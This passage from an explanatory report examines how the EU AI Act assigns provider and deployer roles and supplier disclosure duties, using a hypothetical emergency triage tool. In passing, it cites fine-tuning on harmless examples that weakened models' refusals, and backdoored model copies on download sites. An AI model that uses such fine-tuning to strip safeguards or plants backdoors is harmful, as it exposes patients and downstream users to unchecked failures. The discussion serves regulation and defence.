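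Hospital D could easily face the question about the cut-off. The chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues suggests that D could change which patients the tool misses by adjusting this one setting. If C had tested a range of cut-offs and included that range in its assessment, C would have foreseen any adjustment within it, and D would remain a deployer. Outside the range, D might become the provider. A broad assessment costs C more but gives its customers more freedom, and Schnurr describes the scope as a strategic choice for the provider.

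Changes to a neighbouring system are harder. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and other vendors' systems use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan that its assessment already covered. The system becomes more accurate, so there is probably no substantial modification. But the score now means something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed them.

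The triage tool has a similar problem if B updates its hosted model. C's system changes without C doing anything, and Article 25 does not specify who has "made" the modification. The more natural reading is that C remains the provider, since it chose to build its product on a model it cannot stop from changing. C would then have to determine whether the update requires a new assessment.

The third way is to change the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk when it wasn't before. If D licensed a general chatbot and set it up to rank emergency patients, D would become the provider of a high-risk system without retraining anything. D's role is less clear if nurses use the chatbot only to summarise notes and then rank the patients themselves. Schnurr discusses the same uncertainty for staff who summarise CVs. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers,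 contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

This rule assumes that someone chooses the new purpose. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, might start doing high-risk work that no one assigned to it. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to such cases. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticizes the Act more broadly for relying on clearly separate roles and on systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release.

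Article 25(3) has a separate rule for manufacturers of regulated products that have a high-risk AI system as a safety component. The manufacturer becomes the system's provider if the system goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or enters service under that name later. A company that sells a bedside monitor under its own name with another firm's AI alarm inside would be the provider of the alarm system, even if it had written none of the software.

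The 2026 amendment narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose, as defined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify. C still could not avoid the high-risk rules by describing its tool as a way to shorten queues, because emergency triage is separately listed as a high-risk use.

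### When fine-tuning makes a firm the provider of a model

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model can make a firm the provider of the modified model, in addition to any role it has for the finished system. The Act does not specify when this happens. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that it happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The AI Act Service Desk still gave this test in April 2026.

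For many large language models, the Commission estimates the number of operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose B trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and C fine-tunes it on 200 million tokens.

| | Tokens for this model | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| B's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2×10²³ |
| One third of the original training | 5 trillion | 2.4×10²³ |
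| Fallback if the original figure is unknown | About 690 billion | 3.3×10²² |
| C's fine-tuning | 200 million | 9.6×10¹⁸ |

C's fine-tuning would have to be 25,000 times larger to reach the one-third threshold. The original training and the fine-tuning involve the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on tokens, and C would need more than 5 trillion. Each pass over the same data counts toward the total, but ten passes would bring C to only 2 billion.

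The fallback applies if C cannot be expected to know how much computing power B used and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose at 10²³, and the Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵. For any model trained with more computing power than the relevant level, the fallback threshold is lower than a third of the amount actually used. In the example it is about seven times lower, but C's fine-tuning is still around 3,500 times too small to reach it.

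If C fine-tunes B's model through an API, B may count as the one modifying it. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

One obvious objection to the compute test is that a little training can change a model's behaviour a lot. In the *SafeGene* experiments, 9,000 harmless examples were enough to weaken models' refusals. Even if each example had contained 1,000 tokens, one pass would have used only 9 million, whereas developers train base models on trillions. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also list changes that need no training, such as new instructions, a different randomness setting, or a set of documents for the model to consult. They would combine the compute test with an assessment of whether the modification adds or increases risk.

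The Commission concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, but prefers it because firms can estimate it fairly easily. It expects few modifications to meet the threshold now and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Because the test is only indicative, a small modification with a large effect on capabilities could in principle still make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, since it presents the one-third figure as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

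A better reply is that a lower threshold would do little for the triage patient. As the provider of a modified model without systemic risk, C would mainly have to document its changes, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. It would not have to test whether the ranks had become less accurate. C will have to meet accuracy requirements anyway, as the provider of a high-risk system. The objection is stronger in the case of a firm that fine-tunes a model and publishes it without building a product. Such a firm could weaken the model's refusals without taking on any of a model provider's duties to the companies that use it next.

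If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier that passes the threshold must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the systemic risks of the modified model.

### The roles of firms A to D

C is the provider of the triage tool from the start because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, so none of the three triggers is needed. They would matter if B had supplied a finished general-purpose assistant instead of a model. In a similar case, where a company turns such an assistant into a recruiting tool, Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider by changing the assistant's purpose. C would have the same duties either way, but B's duty to help C would have a different legal basis.

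| Company | Role under the Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A, maker of the encoder | Component supplier, probably without a provider's duties | The encoder is general enough to count as a general-purpose model |
| B, maker of the base model | Provider of a general-purpose model | B also sells its own triage tool and becomes the provider of that system too |
| B's cloud host | Not a provider of B's model | The host has a model developed and markets it under its own name |
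| C, maker of the triage tool | Provider of a high-risk system | Another firm rebrands or substantially modifies the tool; very extensive fine-tuning would add the role of model provider |
| D, the hospital | Deployer | D rebrands the tool, modifies it substantially or builds its own |

C is the provider whether the fault came from A's encoder, from C's fine-tuning or from the way the parts fit together. A regulator can therefore hold C to account without first tracing the fault. However, C has the most duties and may not be the company best able to repair the component.

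### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. As of December 2026, the main dates are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; duties on AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment softened |
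| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
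| 2 August 2028 | Rules for systems that are high-risk under product-safety law |

William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the two high-risk dates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the bans. B has duties today, while C and D have few under the Act beyond supporting their staff's knowledge of AI. The triggers in Article 25 transfer a high-risk provider's obligations, so they will have little effect until those obligations start. If C's tool is high-risk on both grounds, it would be safest for C to prepare for December 2027.

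B's deadline depends on when it first released the model. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large initial training run as a single model. The AI Act Service Desk accepts that a version released now may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply. C can infer little about B's duties from a new version number and would need to ask B which training run the version comes from.

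A similar rule may help C. Under the original timetable, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began came under them only if someone later modified them significantly. Systems that public authorities use had a separate deadline in 2030. If the same applies to the new dates, C could sell its tool before December 2027 and avoid most of the duties until it makes a significant change.

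Guidance on the hardest questions is behind schedule. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 June. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported then that the final version had no clear date. As of June, according to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. He suggests that the guidelines list which changes count as substantial and which do not, as existing EU guidance on medical-device software does. Until such guidelines are final, C and D would benefit from writing down which changes C's assessment covers.

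### Developers and deployers in other laws

Colorado's 2024 AI act has two main roles. A developer builds a high-risk system or intentionally and substantially modifies one, and a deployer uses one. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must manage risks and assess the system's impact. As enacted, the act counts a deliberate change as substantial if it creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, so a small amount of fine-tuning could make a firm a developer. The Commission's test for models, by contrast, is based mainly on computing power. Colorado's lawmakers have since postponed the act and reconsidered its scope, so a firm should check the current statute before relying on these definitions.

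South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, divides the roles differently from the EU Act. It distinguishes companies that develop and supply AI from companies that use that AI to offer their own products or services. B would fall into the first group and C most naturally into the second, although C is the provider under the EU Act. Hospital D only uses the finished tool, so it fits better into the Korean act's separate category of users. A company that sells in several countries therefore has to work out its role under each law, because "developer", "deployer" and "user" may not mean the same thing in all of them.

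## What the component supplier has to disclose

C is responsible for the whole triage tool, but only A and B know how they made the encoder and the base model. Three provisions of the EU AI Act can require a supplier to share this kind of information. Article 53(1)(b) applies to makers of general-purpose models. Article 25(2) applies to a company that sold a finished AI system if another firm has since become that system's provider. Article 25(4) applies to almost anyone who supplies part of a high-risk system. Each provision has exceptions, and A may not have to disclose anything to C under any of the three.

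### Documentation for general-purpose models

The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires B to write documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also include every item in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Most are descriptive: the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence, its usage policy (the supplier's rules on what the model may be used for), its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the tools an integrator needs. B must also describe the type and origin of its data and how it curated the data.

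Annex XII has no entry for test results, error rates or known failures. B must record its evaluation results, but in separate documentation that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. If B knows that its model tends to treat very short nursing notes as unremarkable, it could complete every entry in the annex without mentioning this. Withholding the information would probably still breach the general duty to explain the model's limitations, but C would have to suspect a problem before it could ask about it. B can also invoke trade secrets, and Article 53 gives no method for weighing them against an integrator's need to know.

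Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the maker publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The maker must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk are not exempt.

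### The Code of Practice and its form

Independent experts turned these duties into a procedure in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof.

A signatory publishes contact details for integrators, gives them the current documentation and keeps earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. If an integrator asks for further information that it needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, the signatory provides it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

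The documentation itself can take the form of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which each item carries a mark for its intended readers. Integrators should receive their items without asking, while authorities have to request theirs. The authorities' version is much fuller:

| Subject | What integrators receive | What authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system | The same |
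| Number of parameters | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion | The AI Office gets a figure; national authorities get the range |
| Training data | Type, broad sources such as web crawling, and how the maker processed it | Also its amount, how the maker selected it, and its subject areas, regions and languages |
| Bias in the training data | Nothing | Any methods the maker used to address it |
| Computing power used for training | Nothing | An estimate |
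| Proof that a copy is authentic | Nothing | For example, a hash, a code calculated from the file that changes if the file does |

Integrators could use several of the items they don't receive. For example, the computing power figure would help a firm whose fine-tuning comes close to the Commission's one-third threshold. A hash would let an integrator check that nobody had tampered with its downloaded copy of a model, which would help against planted backdoors of the kind Liu and Zhang studied.

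The range for the parameter count is also odd, because Annex XII requires the number. The annex is law, unlike the Code, so an integrator that needs the exact figure has good grounds to ask for it.

Like the annex, the form has no field for test results or known failures, so the 14-day rule is probably the most useful part of the Code for C. C will learn more from a specific question than from a general one, because B can less easily answer it with a standard brochure. For example, C could ask "How often does the model rate a note of fewer than ten words as non-urgent?" instead of "What are the model's limitations?" If B has never measured that rate, C at least learns that it has to do so itself.

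The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Alibaba, which both publish widely used open-weight models, are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed have the same duties under Article 53, but the 14-day deadline doesn't bind them.

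### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

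Integrators also have their own complaints channel. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes it as open to companies that believe a model maker has fallen short on matters such as technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. C could use this channel if B ignored its questions.

A complaint may put pressure on B without getting C the answer, because the AI Office has to keep what it obtains confidential. If B released its model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply, so C has few grounds for a complaint before then.

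### When another firm takes over a finished system

A firm that becomes the provider of someone else's system, for instance by giving it a high-risk purpose, needs information from the company that first sold it. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate. The amended text from the AI Act Service Desk specifies that, where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the obligations of a high-risk provider
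- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If hospital D turned B's general chatbot into a triage tool, B would have to tell D about any known weakness in handling medical abbreviations and give D a way to test the chatbot. That is much more than Annex XII guarantees to C.

However, B has to report only the weaknesses it knows about. It doesn't have to look for others, and a supplier that does little testing will have few weaknesses to report. D would have to find the rest through its own tests.

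The duty in Article 25(2) also applies only to providers of AI systems. In the main example, A supplies an encoder and B supplies a model, and neither is a finished system. C therefore can't use the article against either of them.

A supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exemption can only help a supplier whose system wasn't already high-risk. C couldn't rely on it if a medical supplier rebranded the triage tool, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

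It is less certain how clearly the supplier has to exclude high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on the related question of when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk in its own right. Under the draft, the provider must exclude high-risk uses in all its relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If a court applied the same standard to Article 25(2), B couldn't advertise its chatbot to emergency departments and then refuse to help D because of one line in its terms.

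### The written agreement

Article 25(4) covers a much wider group of suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for that system. The agreement must specify, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

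C's obligations, rather than a fixed list, determine what B must provide under this article. C must show that its tool is accurate enough for emergency patients, so the agreement could cover B's error rates on medical notes even though Annex XII does not.

Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The maker of a general-purpose model released under such a licence therefore needs a written agreement with any integrator that builds the model into a high-risk system, even though the maker owes integrators no documentation under Article 53 unless the model has systemic risk.

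### Whether A owes C anything

A's encoder is probably not a general-purpose model, so Article 53 doesn't apply. It also isn't a system, so Article 25(2) doesn't apply. That leaves Article 25(4), but it has become less clear since the 2026 amendment whether the exemption in that article covers A.

The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things that require an agreement. Before that, the rule covered models as components, and free models that weren't general-purpose were exempt as components too. The exemption, however, still mentions only tools, services, processes and components.

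One can argue from this that A's encoder is no longer exempt. The statute lists models and components separately, so it seems to treat them as different things, and the exemption extends only to components. The exemption also leaves out "AI system", which is in the main list, so legislators may have left out "AI model" deliberately.

But the opposite reading seems better. The exemption covers components "other than general-purpose AI models", and that exclusion would be unnecessary if models were not components. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, also counts models as components, though he wrote before the amendment took effect. The stricter reading would also be hard to apply, because A doesn't know who downloads its encoder but would need a written agreement with every firm that builds it into a high-risk system.

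Both readings assume that A's licence is free and open-source, which requires more than charging nothing. A may lose the exemption if, for example, the licence bans commercial or medical use.

| If A's encoder is ... | Documentation under Article 53(1)(b) | Written agreement under Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary model with a free and open-source licence | No | Probably not, but the 2026 wording leaves room for doubt |
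| an ordinary model with a more restrictive licence | No | Yes |
| a general-purpose model with a free and open-source licence | Only if it has systemic risk | Yes |
| a general-purpose model with a more restrictive licence | Yes | Yes |

On the likelier reading, these provisions don't require A to tell C that A's training set contained almost no photographs of dark skin, even if A knows this. C would have to rely on what A chooses to publish and on C's own tests.

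### How information could reach the integrator

B clearly has to help C under Article 25(4), but C buys access to the model through a cloud host and has no contract with B. The most detailed analysis of how the article could work in such cases is Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. The project received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for the content. Microsoft offers other firms' models through its cloud and would benefit if the law required less of suppliers, so it has a stake in what Schnurr says about the limits of their duties.

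He compares two ways for C to get information. If it flows directly, C has a separate agreement with every supplier, including B. If it flows along the chain, C deals only with the companies it already buys from, so C would ask the host, and the host would get the answer from B.

The wording of Article 25(4) favours direct agreements, because it mentions only the high-risk provider and its supplier. But a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. Schnurr gives the example of an AI financial adviser that coordinates separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model. The agents may also use outside services, such as a search engine, while they work. The search company may not know that it is contributing to such a system. If a similar system were used to analyse job applications, a high-risk use, its provider might be unable to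 find every supplier and sign an agreement with each.

Schnurr therefore prefers the chain. It requires fewer agreements, and each company only has to know its own suppliers. He finds some support in one of the Act's recitals, which refers to inputs that the provider itself has "incorporated" into the system.

Disclosure is weakest beyond C's direct suppliers. As Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) specifies little about what B owes the host, so that depends on their contract. The host may also lose detail when it relays questions and answers. If C asks about short nursing notes and the host forwards a general question about accuracy, B's reply will be of little use.

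Suppliers should disclose some information without being asked. If B plans to update its model, it should tell C, because C can't know to ask. In other cases the integrator has to ask, because only it knows what it needs. After the patient's injury, for example, C might ask B how the model handled a particular note, a question B could hardly have anticipated. Schnurr recommends that agreements provide for both kinds of disclosure. To send information unasked, a supplier has to stay in contact with its integrators, which is difficult for A because people can download its encoder anonymously.

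He would also have the method of disclosure depend on how sensitive the information is. Suppliers could publish an input's purpose, main functions and version. They could share test procedures and performance figures privately under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator or a trusted private firm could examine highly sensitive information, such as security weaknesses or data sources, on the integrator's behalf.

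C would then get an assurance instead of the facts. This might be enough for a security weakness that B has already fixed, but if the problem is too few photographs of dark skin, C needs the details to correct for it. The Act also provides no separate legal basis for this channel, since suppliers owe the information to the high-risk provider. Schnurr thinks contracts could allow for a private examiner. Sending the information to a regulator instead of C would be a bigger step, because it changes who the supplier owes the duty to.

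### What each high-risk requirement calls for

The Act doesn't specify what an agreement under Article 25(4) should contain. Schnurr takes six of the requirements that C has to meet and proposes, as a basis for discussion, what suppliers might share for each. The examples in the last column apply his categories to the triage tool.

| C's obligation | What a supplier might share | Example |
|---|---|---|
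| Risk management | The component's intended purpose, risks the supplier has identified, measures against them, and the scope of its tests | Whether A ever considered medical photographs |
| Data governance | Content and quality of the data, known gaps, results of bias checks | How many of A's training images show dark skin |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Average performance, how it varies between settings, what makes it worse, vulnerabilities, patches | Whether the encoder does worse on dimly lit photographs |
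| Record-keeping | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to relevant ones | B's record of the request that contained the patient's notes |
| Monitoring after sale | Newly found risks and limitations, changes of purpose, updates | Notice that B is about to replace its model |
| Reporting serious incidents | Incidents in other products with the same component, corrective measures, recalls | Whether another hospital's software has missed similar patients |

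These categories cover much more than the Code's form. Schnurr regards the form as a natural starting point for general-purpose models but expects providers of high-risk systems to need more information. Data gaps and bias results are good examples of what they would need, and they matter most for the triage patient.

C can test the finished tool's accuracy on its own, but Schnurr argues that sharing performance data makes the assessment easier and helps the integrator find the cause of a weakness. For example, C could compare its results with A's to see whether the encoder already performed poorly on certain images before fine-tuning.

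C has fewer alternatives after an accident. A company that uses a model through an API typically cannot see the supplier's logs. The Act requires C to investigate a serious incident, but the article on incidents does not require suppliers to help. B has to assist only as far as Article 25(4) requires, so C would be wise to include incident support and access to logs in the agreement from the start.

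Integrators can't ask for everything. In Schnurr's view, a request is legitimate if the information is necessary for a particular obligation under the Act, and the case for it is stronger the more the component affects the system's risks. C could justify detailed questions about the encoder that reads its photographs, but hardly about a service that formats dates. Suppliers with thousands of customers have reason to object to speculative questions, which in large numbers would also delay answers to the important ones.

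### Whether suppliers should be able to opt out

Beyond filtering requests, Schnurr proposes that Article 25(4) should bind a supplier only if it has a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerning that system. He would also let suppliers exclude high-risk use in their terms. The exclusion wouldn't release a supplier that has such a contract and whose conduct, such as marketing its product for high-risk uses, shows that it knew of and accepted the use.

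His main reason is that duties designed for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services whose owners never intended to take part. If suppliers find the demands uncertain or excessive, they may also refuse to serve fields like medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how many suppliers would refuse.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to make an agreement. If the duty began only once they had a contract about the system, a supplier could avoid it by never signing one. Legislators also revised Articles 25(2) and 25(4) at the same time, but only Article 25(2) exempts suppliers that rule out high-risk use. If legislators had wanted the same exemption in Article 25(4), they could easily have added it.

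It would also weaken C's position considerably, because C's contract is with the cloud host and B would owe C nothing directly. The host would owe C information that it mostly doesn't have, and C would depend on whatever B had promised the host.

A supplier can easily opt out. B could exclude high-risk use in its standard terms and offer different terms to customers large enough to negotiate. Schnurr expects competition to help, since integrators have an incentive to choose suppliers that support their compliance. But he concedes that unequal bargaining power may prevent some agreements, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident. Cobbe and colleagues' account of take-it-or-leave-it contracts gives some reason to think that small integrators would often lack the bargaining power to get an agreement.

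His argument is strongest for a search engine that an AI agent consults, because the engine's owner has no practical way to sign an agreement with every company whose agent runs a search. The argument is much weaker for a firm like B, which sells a general-purpose model to businesses through a host and can expect some of them to work in high-risk fields. Keeping the duty for such suppliers and letting the host pass the questions on would make more sense.

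### What suppliers publish in practice

Large developers disclose much less than an integrator would want. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators, on subjects such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall is not purely a decline in openness. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies were least open about. The scores date from before the AI Office could impose fines.

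For open-weight models, the main source of information is the model card, a document in which the developer describes how the model was made, how it performs and what its limits are. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had a usage policy.

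The figure for safety probably makes the cards look more useful than they are. The researchers searched for safety-related keywords, so a card could score well by mentioning a risk that nobody had tested for. They found that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested the model or when it fails. Only 183 of the 500 models had a card with keywords from the "harmful bias and homogenization" category. An integrator in C's position, looking for results by skin tone, would therefore often find no mention of bias.

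More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. The download result is only weak evidence against Schnurr's hope that customers will reward helpful suppliers, because most people who download a free model are probably not building high-risk products, and all 500 models were already popular.

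Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" to address these gaps. It would put a model's origins first: which other models it derives from, whether it learned from their outputs, and whether another AI judged its answers during training. They call the lack of this information a "hidden heritage" problem, since integrators can't tell, for example, whether a model's refusals come from its maker or from an earlier system. The card would also replace general warnings with known failure modes and the model's observed behaviour under realistic misuse. Benchmark scores would be optional.

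C could use this to find out whether two encoders learned from the same earlier model. If they did, they may share its weaknesses, and C would know not to treat one as an independent check on the other. But the patient's injury had nothing to do with misuse. C needs to know how well the encoder works on different skin tones, and a card that treats these measurements as secondary may leave them out.

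One objection to compulsory disclosure is that it often fails, as with privacy notices that few people read. Chae and colleagues reply that integrators have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers, which seems right. They respond less convincingly to the objection that developers write their own cards and can choose what to reveal, suggesting outside audits and checks by the sites that host the models. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether better documentation reduces misuse.

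### Licences that conflict with usage policies

Usage policies are meant to prevent companies from using a model in ways its maker never intended, which a model card can't do. But the licence often undermines these policies. In the same sample, 61.4% of the models had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). These licences were written for software and give everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work.

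Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, have permissive licences, but Alibaba also publishes a usage policy on its website that neither the model cards nor the licences mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for such restrictions, because it grants its rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to when users had no real notice of them. Even a valid policy is hard to enforce, because the maker of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their copies.

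If A releases its encoder under Apache 2.0 but writes on its website that nobody should use it for medical purposes, C could probably still use it in the triage tool without breaching the licence. The statement may still count against C in a dispute over blame, since A had warned C that the encoder was not designed for patients.

Some developers put the restrictions into the licence itself. Meta does this for its Llama models, and 17.8% of the sample had a custom licence of this kind. Chae and colleagues want to make the practice standard with a revised version of Apache 2.0 and an attached usage policy. The revised licence would also cover training data, the use of a model's outputs to train other models, and rights other than copyright, because copyright may not protect model weights. They admit that enforcement would remain difficult, because violations are hard to detect, laws differ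 between countries, and the two sides may have very unequal resources.

In the EU, such a licence could also lose A the exemption in Article 25(4). That exemption depends on a free and open-source licence, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict the field of use. A binding ban on medical use would give A a better legal claim against a firm like C, but A might then need written agreements with integrators in other high-risk fields, such as hiring, that it could have avoided by leaving the encoder unrestricted.

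## Recording components and passing on warnings

A supplier can fully disclose a weakness and still fail to reach everyone whose products have it. Suppose A learns, a year after releasing its encoder, that a download site has been offering a copy with a hidden backdoor. C can act on A's warning only if it knows which of its products contain the encoder and which copy it downloaded. Hospital D, which may never have heard of A, needs the same information about C's tool.

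### What a bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software, including the parts inside those parts. The US government first published minimum contents for such lists in 2021. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote the current version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, with partners in 13 other countries and published it on 29 July 2026. For each part, the list should give the name, version, producer, licence, hash, at least one identifier, and the other parts it depends on.

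An identifier is a standard name that lets a program look the part up in databases of known flaws. It doesn't prove what is in the file, since two files can have the same name and version number but different contents. To confirm the contents, C has to compare its copy's hash with the one A published.

When someone finds a security flaw, the part's producer can publish an advisory, a notice that identifies the affected versions in a form programs can read. C's software compares the advisory with all of C's bills of materials and reports any match. C can then publish its own advisory to tell customers whether its product is affected. The product may be unaffected, for example because it never uses the flawed function, and telling hospitals this early saves them unnecessary work.

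A search that finds nothing is also useful, but only if the list is complete. CISA therefore wants lists to include parts at every level. Whoever writes a list should mark missing information as unknown if they don't have it, and as withheld if they have it but won't share it. C can press B for a hash that B is withholding, but asking won't help if nobody knows which images A trained on.

### What AI adds

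CISA applies its minimum elements to AI software but adds no fields for AI. For those it refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The group consists of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, working with the European Commission. Its list is voluntary and comes on top of the general elements. It has seven clusters:

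| Cluster | What it records | Example from the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the bill of materials, when and with what software, and the author's digital signature | C's signature and the date |
| System-level properties | The system's parts, how data moves between them, and the intended application | Photographs go to the encoder and notes to B's hosted model |
| Models | Version, producers, hash, architecture, training, licence, known limitations and lineage | C's encoder descends from A's |
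| Datasets | Content, origin, sensitivity, statistical properties and licence | C's photographs came from three hospitals |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware the system needs to run | The library that loads the encoder |
| Security properties | Protective measures, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities | The page where A posts advisories |
| Key performance indicators | Security measurements and operating figures such as uptime and response time | How long the tool takes to return a rank |

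The two documents treat fine-tuned models differently. CISA wants one producer for each part. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several, so C could name both A and itself for the fine-tuned encoder. CISA defines a dependency as a part that another part needs in order to operate. C's fine-tuned encoder runs without A's original, so an author who followed only that definition could leave A out. The G7 group includes parts that are "largely derived" from others, and it has a lineage entry for the model that a developer fine-tuned. CISA also lets authors omit files that contain no code, and a file of weights arguably contains none. C therefore needs the AI elements as well as the general ones.

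Specialists welcomed the list with reservations, according to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on bills of materials, said the elements were potential rather than minimum ones, since none is mandatory. Dmitry Raidman, whose company has built software to generate such lists, thought the elements covered 80 to 90% of what is needed but did not adequately address what happens while a system is running. That gap affects C, because B can change its hosted model after C has written the record.

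### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models

Most bills of materials use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Both were designed for ordinary software and later gained fields for AI.

CycloneDX has separate component types for models and datasets. A model's entry can include a model card, with fields for its architecture, training data, performance and technical limitations. A performance figure can refer to a "slice" of the test data, so C could record the tool's accuracy on dark skin separately. A component's entry can also have a pedigree field, which lists the components it was derived from.

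SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and datasets. It puts more emphasis on the links between entries, which have types such as "trained on", "tested on" and "descendant of". An author can record known bias in a dataset and the decision threshold behind a performance figure. C could record its cut-off in the threshold field.

Few organisations produce these records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping records current, and adds that partly incompatible formats confuse developers. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. But if A writes a record in SPDX and C converts it to CycloneDX, C should check that the conversion kept the lineage and dataset entries.

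### A warning travels from A to D

A shortened record for the triage tool, version 3.2, might look like this. The details are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| Part | Producer | Version | Hash | Derived from | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
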